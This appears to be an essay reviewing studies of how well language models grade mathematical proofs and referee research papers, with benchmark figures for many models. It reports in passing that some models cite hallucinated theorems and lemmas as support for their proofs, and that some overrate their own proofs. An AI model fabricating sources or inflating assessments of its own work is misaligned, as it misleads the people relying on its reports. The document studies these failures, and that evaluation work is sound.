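Someone who checks only the final answer would give this solution full marks, and models are very good at checking final answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the final answers of 800 solutions with the known answers. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

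To grade a proof, a judge has to find any errors and decide how serious they are. Mathematicians often leave out obvious steps, so the judge also has to distinguish gaps that any reader could fill from gaps that hide a mistake. To give partial credit, it must estimate how much of the problem the rest of the proof solves. Experts can disagree about each of these judgments.

### Competition proofs marked right or wrong

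*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect and accepted 43%.

The corpus shows that a correct final answer does not guarantee a valid proof. On a set of problems with final answers, requiring a valid proof as well reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

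Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge makes a mistake with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives a $p$ of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models as judges on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models matched the human label.

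| Judge model | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| o3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored below the 64% that a judge would get on this set by rejecting every proof. GPT-5 was about as good as a human judge. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only 95% of them. In that case, and if GPT-5 and the humans err independently, GPT-5 was wrong on about 6% of proofs when it gave one verdict per proof and 5% when it gave five.

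These figures also put an upper bound of about 17% on GPT-5's false acceptance rate. That would be the rate if all of the roughly 31 verdicts that differed from the labels were false acceptances, since the set contained about 187 incorrect proofs.

For most of the project, the human judges saw o4-mini's list of possible problems in each proof, which could have made their labels more like a model's. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges agreed with o4-mini more often after they started seeing these lists, and found no significant change.

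### Grades from 0 to 7

Math competitions give partial credit for proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) introduces ProofBench to test whether models can do the same. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts with national olympiad or similar experience graded the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one expert, the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

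Each problem has a reference solution and a marking scheme. One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Under its scheme, a proof earns one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of the three main steps. A proof with a flawed last step can get at most 5 points, and just naming the right theorems earns nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts used the schemes as guides and could give full marks to a valid proof that used a different approach.

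Ma and colleagues used this dataset to design a judge called ProofGrader. They first gave o3 only the problem, the proof and general instructions, then tested the effect of each addition.

| What o3 received | Average error in points | Within one point of experts | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.680 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution added | 1.330 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
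| Marking scheme added | 1.069 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both added | 0.964 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| Both added, median of five runs | 0.926 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

The last row is for ProofGrader. The marking scheme alone reduced the average error by 0.61 points, and the reference solution alone reduced it by 0.35. Together they reduced it by 0.72, so the scheme already provides much of the reference solution's benefit. Taking the median of five runs reduced the error by only about 0.05 points, from an average of 0.981 for a single run.

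Without the scheme and the reference solution, o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points scored 0.8 points lower than they did when o3 had that material. Ma and colleagues think o3 couldn't tell how far a proof had got towards a solution, and this might have led it to give scores nearer the middle.

Some of the improvement may come from matching how these particular experts graded, because they used the same marking schemes the model was given. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its grades moved further from the experts'. Users checking a proof rarely have a marking scheme, so the first row of the table is closer to ordinary use than the last.

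A two-pass grading procedure helped the weaker o4-mini but made o3 less accurate. The model first listed the proof's errors and gave a right-or-wrong verdict, then graded the proof. With this procedure, o3's average error rose from 0.964 to 1.065.

### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader can find the best proof in a batch. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts graded all 464. A judge then chose one proof per problem, and its score was the average expert grade of those proofs.

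| Who chose | Average expert grade of the chosen proofs |
|---|---|
| o3, marking each proof right or wrong | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Experts | 4.62 |

The experts' figure is the highest possible because it comes from always choosing the proof with the best expert grade. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simple judge and that maximum (1.66 of 2.14 points).

The 2.48 result comes from a judge that only sorts proofs into right and wrong, not from picking proofs at random. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to the judge's inability to choose among proofs within each group. But if a problem has at least one complete proof and the judge sorts correctly, every proof in the "right" group should be good. I therefore suspect that some of the gap comes from flawed proofs that this simple judge accepted.

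ProofGrader's success here doesn't mean that its individual grades are right. A judge that overrated all 16 proofs by two points would choose the same proof as an accurate judge. The chosen proof was also often incomplete, since even the best available proofs averaged 4.62 out of 7.

### Judges that write their own marking scheme

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, tested whether a model can grade proofs without the experts' scheme. They used proofs that a dozen models had written for problems from the 2025 IMO and USA Math Olympiad (USAMO). Human judges had graded each proof from 0 to 7. They first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each proof step by step, find all the errors and grade it.

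Gemini's grades differed from the human grades by 2.32 points on average. Giving every proof the average grade would have given an average error of only 1.87. Gemini's grades still correlated with the human ones (0.66), because it recognised complete proofs fairly well. Its main problem was that it almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress.

In RefGrader, the model groups known solutions from an online forum and finds the group most similar to the proof. It then splits that solution into its main steps, distributes the seven points among them and grades the proof by this scheme. The best version had an average error of 1.26 points. Showing the model a similar solution without having it write a scheme reduced the error only from 2.32 to 2.27.

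Gemini wrote these grading schemes itself, so knowing the human graders' scheme can't explain the improvement. The extra computation can't explain it either, since averaging repeated grades brought no consistent gain in most versions. But the method needs known solutions to the problem, which a new theorem doesn't have.

The results also help explain why a reference solution made no significant difference in the Open Proof Corpus. There, the judges only had to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. According to Mahdavi and colleagues, Gemini could already do that well but struggled with partial credit.

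Luong and colleagues built a similar grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad problems, by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. They had it grade 840 proofs by 14 models and compared each model's average grade with its average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. For 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87.

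These correlations compare averages over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel out. Luong and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 individual proofs, without a reference solution or guidelines. The models sorted the proofs into four categories of roughly equal size (correct, almost correct, partially correct and incorrect). The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The two tests differ in both the averaging and the help the judges received, so one can't say how much each affected the results. Luong and colleagues recommend that humans check individual grades even when the judge has a reference solution.

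### Errors planted in correct solutions

In the studies so far, the errors were ones the models happened to make. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025. Each error was meant to lose a particular number of points under the marking scheme. Replacing "3 and 4" with "2 and 6" in the proof about 12 would be an error of this kind. The resulting set of 48 solutions is called Trojan-Bench.

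Two experts graded the solutions independently. They gave the same grade in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76.

No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 runs. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best result was 0.53. The table shows four of the models when given both. The last column shows results for MABGrader, a procedure by Ospanov and colleagues. In it, the model writes an argument for each possible grade, then repeatedly rates how fair the most promising grades are.

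| Judge model | Kappa, majority of 16 | Average overrating | Kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models overrated the flawed solutions by more than a point. ProofGrader's instructions made little difference, with kappas between 0.27 and 0.66. So ProofGrader's design, which worked well with o3 on ordinary model-written proofs, did not make these newer models reliable at grading proofs with planted errors.

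Planted errors may be harder to notice because the rest of the proof comes from a correct solution, so a model that compares it with the reference solution will find that they match almost everywhere. But with only 48 solutions to six problems, a few different grades could change the ranking of the models, and the gap between 0.66 and the experts' 0.76 may be partly chance.

### University mathematics

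*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 course-level problems rather than competition problems. They are at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level and cover ten subjects, including analysis and graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements.

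A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows small gaps in the presentation but not in the logic. The percentages below compare three of the seven judge models with the experts.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | about 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | about 2.5 |

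(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns.)

DeepSeek V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It accepted two in five flawed proofs and rejected one in eight valid ones. GPT-5.2 Pro was the most accurate overall, but the experts had rejected about one in six of the proofs it passed.

The share of passed proofs that are flawed depends heavily on which model wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote valid proofs for only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. If GPT-5.2 Pro's grading error rates were the same on these proofs as overall, more than half of those it passed would be flawed. Gemini 3 Pro's proofs were valid 86.4% of the time across all subjects, and by the same calculation about 6% of those that passed would be flawed. The actual error rates probably vary, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

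Errors by the experts could account for some of the 38%. If their final labels were wrong 5% of the time, like those of a single judge in the Open Proof Corpus, about 11% of the proofs they failed would be valid, and GPT-5.2 Pro's corrected false acceptance rate would be about 30%.

Even that is far above GPT-5's maximum of 17% on competition proofs, although GPT-5.2 Pro is the newer model. The difference could be due to the subject matter or to the proofs themselves. Gonzalez and colleagues describe many near misses, which are well organised and mostly right but contain a fatal gap. In analysis, for example, a proof might show that a sequence of functions converges at every point and then use a theorem that requires it to converge at the same rate everywhere.

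### Credit for polish, missed gaps and unusual routes

The studies found similar mistakes, including that judges reward proofs for looking professional. Ma and colleagues found that, in its worst errors, ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or introduced advanced techniques, even when the central claim was false. In the university study, the grades from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max correlated with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas. The correlations were only about 0.16, so formatting explains little of those models' leniency, and GPT-5.2 Pro's grades showed no such correlation.

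A judge can also find a gap but misjudge how much it matters. ProofGrader often treated a fatal error, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, as a minor lack of justification. It might notice that divisibility by 2 and 6 doesn't imply divisibility by 12, but call this a slip and deduct one point, even though the proof has no other argument for the factor of 12. A judge could make the same mistake with two of the proofs that Gonzalez and colleagues discuss. One, about graphs that could be infinite, assumed that the graph was finite so that the induction would end. The other assumed the correspondence it was supposed to prove and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected.

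Judges also reject valid proofs. Luong and colleagues report that their grader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. For instance, someone could prove the claim about 12 by checking all twelve possible remainders of $n$ after division by 12. This proof is inelegant but complete, and a judge that checks for the steps of the reference solution would give it few points. ProofGrader underrated proofs about as often as it overrated them. It underrated them when it counted one flaw twice, required trivial justifications or penalised a false start that the author later corrected.

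A judge's strictness can depend on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on the scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because the experts accepted routine steps that the proofs had left out. A general instruction to be stricter would help with the high scores in combinatorics but make the low scores in complex analysis even lower.

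The evidence on whether models overrate their own proofs is mixed. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs were least accurate when judging their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 91.6% of o3's. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points, while o3 underrated its own by 0.37. After accounting for proof quality, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for models to favour proofs from their own model family. Still, a user who has a model write a proof shouldn't rely on the same model to check it.

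### What has improved since 2025

Models got much better at grading proofs during 2025. Mahdavi and colleagues cite studies from early that year in which models were often near chance at telling valid olympiad solutions from invalid ones. By August, GPT-5 was about as accurate as a human judge on the Open Proof Corpus. On ProofBench, without a reference solution or marking scheme, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was off by an average of 3.00 points, and o3 was off by 1.68.

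Training on expert verdicts also helps. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small open model on part of their corpus, and this raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, slightly above o3's. The test proofs came from the same kinds of problems as the training proofs, and the gain was smaller on other material.

Progress since then is harder to measure. The results for GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash come from university problems and planted errors, which may be harder to judge than the proofs in the 2025 tests. A fair comparison would require running the newest models on the 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, and GPT-5 on the university proofs. There is much more room for improvement on the university proofs than on the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5 is already close to the score of about 95% that a perfect judge would get because of label errors.

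## How well do models find real errors in research papers?

A research paper can run to dozens of pages and has no reference solution, whereas a proof for an assigned problem is usually a page or two long and its grader knows what it should establish. Most of a paper is usually right, so a referee has to look for a few wrong lines without knowing whether there are any.

### Admitted errors and planted errors

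One way to test a model as a referee is to collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake, and check whether the model finds it in the original version. These mistakes are real, but a paper may contain others, so if the model reports something else, it could be a false alarm or an error that the authors haven't noticed. The test also leaves out errors that authors deny. Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture couldn't be included, even if his critics are right, because he stands by them.

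The other way is to plant an error in a paper that is presumably sound. The researchers then know where the error is and can compare the model's reviews of the paper with and without it. But people may not make the kinds of errors that researchers plant, and some planted errors aren't errors at all. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors such as flipped signs in 74 papers from eight fields. The researchers examined 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 to be real, 2 to be harmless and 5 to be ambiguous. If those 40 are typical, even a perfect referee might find only 83% of the planted errors.

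*FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which human experts also missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper. A model that misses an error may therefore be no worse than the referee it would replace.

### Sixteen allegations per confirmed error

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. Of these, 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. Ten models received the full text and figures and had to list every error with its location. A report counted as correct only if it matched both the location and the description of a confirmed error.

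OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall (21.1%) and precision (6.1%). It found roughly 19 of the 91 errors, which at that precision implies about 315 allegations, or nearly four per paper. Someone using o3 would have had to check about 16 allegations for each confirmed error.

SPOT counts any alleged error that isn't on its list as false, which could understate the models' accuracy. Son and colleagues therefore asked specialists to examine o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments on some withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science. Only one unlisted allegation seemed to be right, in which Gemini flagged a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

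The other allegations were mostly misunderstandings. One mathematics paper had a gap in its core argument that invalidated most of its results, but both models reported problems only in the one section the gap didn't affect. o3 also reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations in a chemistry experiment, but one was measured before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

o3's overall score conceals a large difference between types of error. In four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

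Newer systems do much better on mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single call, while the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into segments and gives more computing time to the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each segment with access to the whole paper, and another agent combines their reports and searches the web to check for made-up claims.

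Jayaram and colleagues list these scores beside SPOT's original 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% includes duplicated figures, and they acknowledge that their grader was more lenient about how a report described an error. o3's 62.6% is a better reference point, although it took four attempts and covered more fields. Some of the retraction notices may also have been in the newer model's training data.

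The paper doesn't report PAT's precision on SPOT, so we don't know how many allegations a reader would have to check. It explains that this matters because if a model lists 10 possible problems per run and each run has a 10% chance of including a critical error, someone who runs it ten times would have to check about 100 allegations to find, on average, one critical error.

### Research mathematics

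The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence introduced a larger test, MathErrataBench, in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It has 717 issues from 200 preprints, mostly on numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate calculation. The team found most of the issues from authors' corrections in later versions. According to a theorem in one preprint, a method's error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, so halving the step would make the error 16 times smaller. Expanding the formula shows that the error shrinks with only the third power, so halving the step makes it 8 times smaller.

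The table shows the percentage of issues that each model found, for some of the 11 models. An issue is serious if fully repairing it requires an essentially new proof or a major loss of content. An overclaim in the text is a statement that is stronger than what the mathematics shows.

| Model | All 717 issues | 47 serious issues | 131 overclaims in the text | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
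| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 95.7 | 74.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 83.0 | 36.6 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 80.9 | 45.0 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5 | 89.4 | 42.0 | 17.0 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 35.7 | 55.3 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6 | 53.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, but part of its lead may come from reporting more issues per paper, about 15 compared with 2 to 7 for the other models. The benchmark measures only recall, so extra reports don't lower a model's score. The papers have 3.6 listed issues on average, so a model that reports two per paper could find little more than half of them, even if every report were correct.

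Astra made about 3,000 reports and found 555 listed issues. The remaining 2,400 or so reports could be real errors or false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) had the same problem with another set of mathematics papers that their authors had corrected. Even after eight runs per paper, its verifiers missed about 40% of the known errors and made several reports per paper that matched no known error. The paper treats its count of false alarms as an upper bound because some of those reports may be right.

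### False alarms on unaltered papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both missed errors and false alarms. They gave reviewers four copies of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. One copy was unaltered, and the other three normally had four planted errors each: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work, and one of a more general kind. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign in a minor term, while a blatant one made the units impossible.

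The 12 reviewers included the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which reads cited papers, checks formulas with computer algebra and runs code to check numbers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%, so Skepthical's extra tools gave it a clear lead only in astrophysics. Much of that lead came from citation errors. Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%.

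The choice of model and prompt mattered a great deal. Here are the shares of astrophysics errors that three models found without tools, in percent:

| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11.9% is surprisingly low for a model that found 55.2% of the SPOT errors in a single call. The planted errors included many small ones, which a referee might not mention. The short prompt was also for a referee report, whereas Jayaram and colleagues asked for a list of errors.

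On the unaltered copies, most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and mathematical allegations were the main source of false positives. This contrasts sharply with SPOT, where about 94% of o3's allegations counted as false. These models are newer, but the counting rules are also very different. Preprints can contain errors that nobody planted, so Zubeldia and colleagues had models and programs check each allegation and confirm the correct ones. They also left out allegations that the reviewer had made tentatively.

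The researchers' count of Skepthical's false alarms could be too low for the same reason that SPOT's count could be too high. Language models did much of the checking, and the researchers compared the procedure with a human's judgment on only one paper. Skepthical's own mathematics module also decided which mathematical allegations were false, so its mistakes could hide some of Skepthical's false alarms.

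### Broken reasoning and British spelling

A referee also has to notice when a paper's conclusions don't follow from its results. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers can do this, using 133 papers that major AI conferences had accepted. They used a language model to create 391 copies with broken reasoning. Some copies presented a correlation as a cause, some claimed a result no experiment supported, and others weakened a result but kept the conclusion. One copy changed the claim that a method outperformed certain earlier methods to say that it outperformed "all existing models".

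Another 540 copies had only cosmetic changes, such as British instead of American spelling or captions moved to the end. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of the reasoning changes and judged that 90% of them made the paper less sound.

Twelve automated reviewers then reviewed the original papers and the altered copies. A reviewer that noticed the broken reasoning should have discussed soundness more, praised the paper less and given it a lower score. But none of the 12 reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to cosmetic changes on any of these measures. To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. It showed a significant difference on all three measures.

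The automated reviewers reacted to cosmetic changes, but not in a consistent direction. When only the surface of a paper changed, the reviews of the two versions shared between 27% and 57% of their points, depending on the reviewer.

These reviewers used models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which are now old. The experiment also measured average changes in the reviews and didn't check whether individual reviews mentioned the flaw. A reviewer might reasonably consider one exaggerated sentence less important than the rest of the paper. Astra's 74% on overclaims suggests that the best models can now notice many such sentences when asked to look for errors. Rerunning the experiment with the best models would show whether they also notice them in an ordinary review, and whether this affects the scores they give.

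### How experts rated 2,960 criticisms

None of these tests shows whether a typical criticism is useful to the paper's authors. Experts have to read the criticisms to judge that. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 mistakes that a GPT-5-based tool had reported in published AI papers, all of them objective ones such as wrong calculations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) covered criticisms of every kind and included human referees for comparison.

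Kim and colleagues used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the pre-review manuscripts were available. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and code. The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Then 45 scientists, each working on papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each.

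The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

- Is it correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper and the criticism states it clearly?
- If so, is it significant, marginally significant (such as a typo) or not worth raising?
- If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for each paper's highest-rated human referee (p = 0.009). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best human. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

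Picking the best of up to three referees after seeing the ratings makes the comparison harder for the models, but other parts of the design helped them. The models could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human referees averaged 8.8 and often included small suggestions. If the composite is roughly the share of good criticisms, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper, while a referee who scored 48.2% and wrote a report of average length would have made about 4.2. The models also had to support each criticism with quotations, which human referees don't usually do.

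Models and human referees can criticize the same paper very differently. In reviewing a paper on simulating how molecules move, a model pointed out that one of the equations becomes unstable when the training examples are too similar. It quoted the line of code that solves the equation without checking for this, and reported that running the code on such examples made it crash. A human referee, who knew what other chemists would want to do with the method, asked whether it could use a more accurate way of describing electrons, which would open up an important application.

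About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human referee had mentioned. But pairs of models overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so adding a second and third model to a panel would bring fewer new points than adding more people.

Kim and colleagues used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the models that the human referees didn't share. Three of them account for most of the incorrect criticisms. The models didn't know a subfield's methodological conventions, so they could mistake standard practice for an error. They also lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files, and they treated minor issues as major ones.

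### What authors said about Google's tool

Google also offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two 2026 conferences, the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). This version used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reviewed over 4,700 papers. The table shows authors' survey responses, in percent.

| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
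|---|---|---|
| Would use it again | 97 | 92.1 |
| Very or mostly helpful | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Found a significant error in the theory | 11.6 | 35.4 |

The first two rows measure satisfaction, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Among STOC authors, 97% would use the tool again, but only 55.8% thought its feedback was mostly factual. Authors can still find the tool useful because they know their own papers well enough to dismiss false alarms quickly. A conference committee or a reader with less expertise would find that harder.

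Only the last row covers confirmed errors, and the authors confirmed them themselves. An error counted if it took them more than an hour to fix. The percentages correspond to about 14 responses from STOC and 259 from ICML. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said the tool found a subtle but fatal bug in his algorithm, which he fixed in time. Another author had to change or add seven or eight pages because of a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months.

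Authors have little reason to invent errors in their own work, so this is good evidence that PAT finds real ones. How often it finds them is less certain, because authors responded to the survey for fewer than one in five papers and may have been more likely to respond if PAT had found something. If PAT found no significant errors in the other papers, it found them in about 6% of all papers. The survey also can't measure how many errors PAT missed.

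### Why good criticisms don't add up to a good verdict

Kim and colleagues rated criticisms, not recommendations to accept or reject a paper. A reviewer can write good criticisms and still make a bad recommendation, because most criticisms have little effect on the recommendation, while a single fatal flaw can decide it.

Suppose a model reviews 100 papers, 5 of which have a fatal flaw. It makes four criticisms of each paper and rejects the paper if it judges any of them fatal. It finds the flaw in 70% of the flawed papers and wrongly reports a fatal flaw in 10% of the sound ones. All its other criticisms are correct. On average, 9.5 of its 400 criticisms are wrong, so almost 98% are correct. But it rejects 3.5 flawed papers and 9.5 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of its rejections are mistakes.

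Models can also reach the wrong verdict by misjudging how serious a flaw is, as they did with proofs. On MathErrataBench, Astra got the severity and the other details exactly right for only 54% of the issues it found. Kim and colleagues similarly found that models exaggerate minor issues.

A verdict on a paper often also depends on its novelty, which models seem to judge poorly. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models propose alternatives based on the same earlier work. Model judges preferred the alternatives, especially when they saw both together. Experts preferred the papers' original questions and found many of the alternatives too narrow or too closely tied to a single earlier paper. The comparison with the model judges somewhat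 favored the alternatives, because it set the best of five generated questions against one original question, but that can't explain why the experts disagreed with the models.

Human verdicts on papers are an unreliable standard too. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Kim and colleagues note that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Even experts therefore can't be expected to match such verdicts closely, and a model's disagreement with a committee doesn't show which of them misjudged the paper.

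## What can expert referees and formal proof checkers settle that a model's verdict cannot?

Conference committees disagree about papers partly because they have to weigh novelty and importance. Whether a proof is correct is a narrower question, so experts should agree on it more often. The best recent evidence comes from First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians. It gives AI systems research problems that someone has solved but whose solutions are not yet published, and specialists referee the answers.

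### Ten unpublished problems

In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could submit answers and nobody graded them formally. The organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They therefore ran the second round themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

One test used ten problems from fields such as geometry, probability and combinatorics. Each problem's contributor had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help.

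One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Server errors at OpenAI prevented ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

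The organisers gave the solutions random animal names so that the referees couldn't see which system had written them. They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and every solution got reports from two or three of them. There were four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct, or is correct but badly written or badly referenced.
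- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant work.
- Reject: the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

Referees separated minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fill the gap without having to check the repair.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
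| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two grades counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's developers reported technical faults that had corrupted its run, so its result is weak evidence of what the design can do.

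### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. The justification for a crucial claim might be an appeal to "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that doesn't contain the claim.

The clearest example is ChatGPT's answer to a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT. The answer cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. One referee said the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

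On a probability problem, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas they attributed to the literature. The referees found neither lemma in the papers ChatGPT cited. They also noticed that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would amount to an open conjecture, so no existing paper could have settled it. They constructed an explicit counterexample to the UCLA version.

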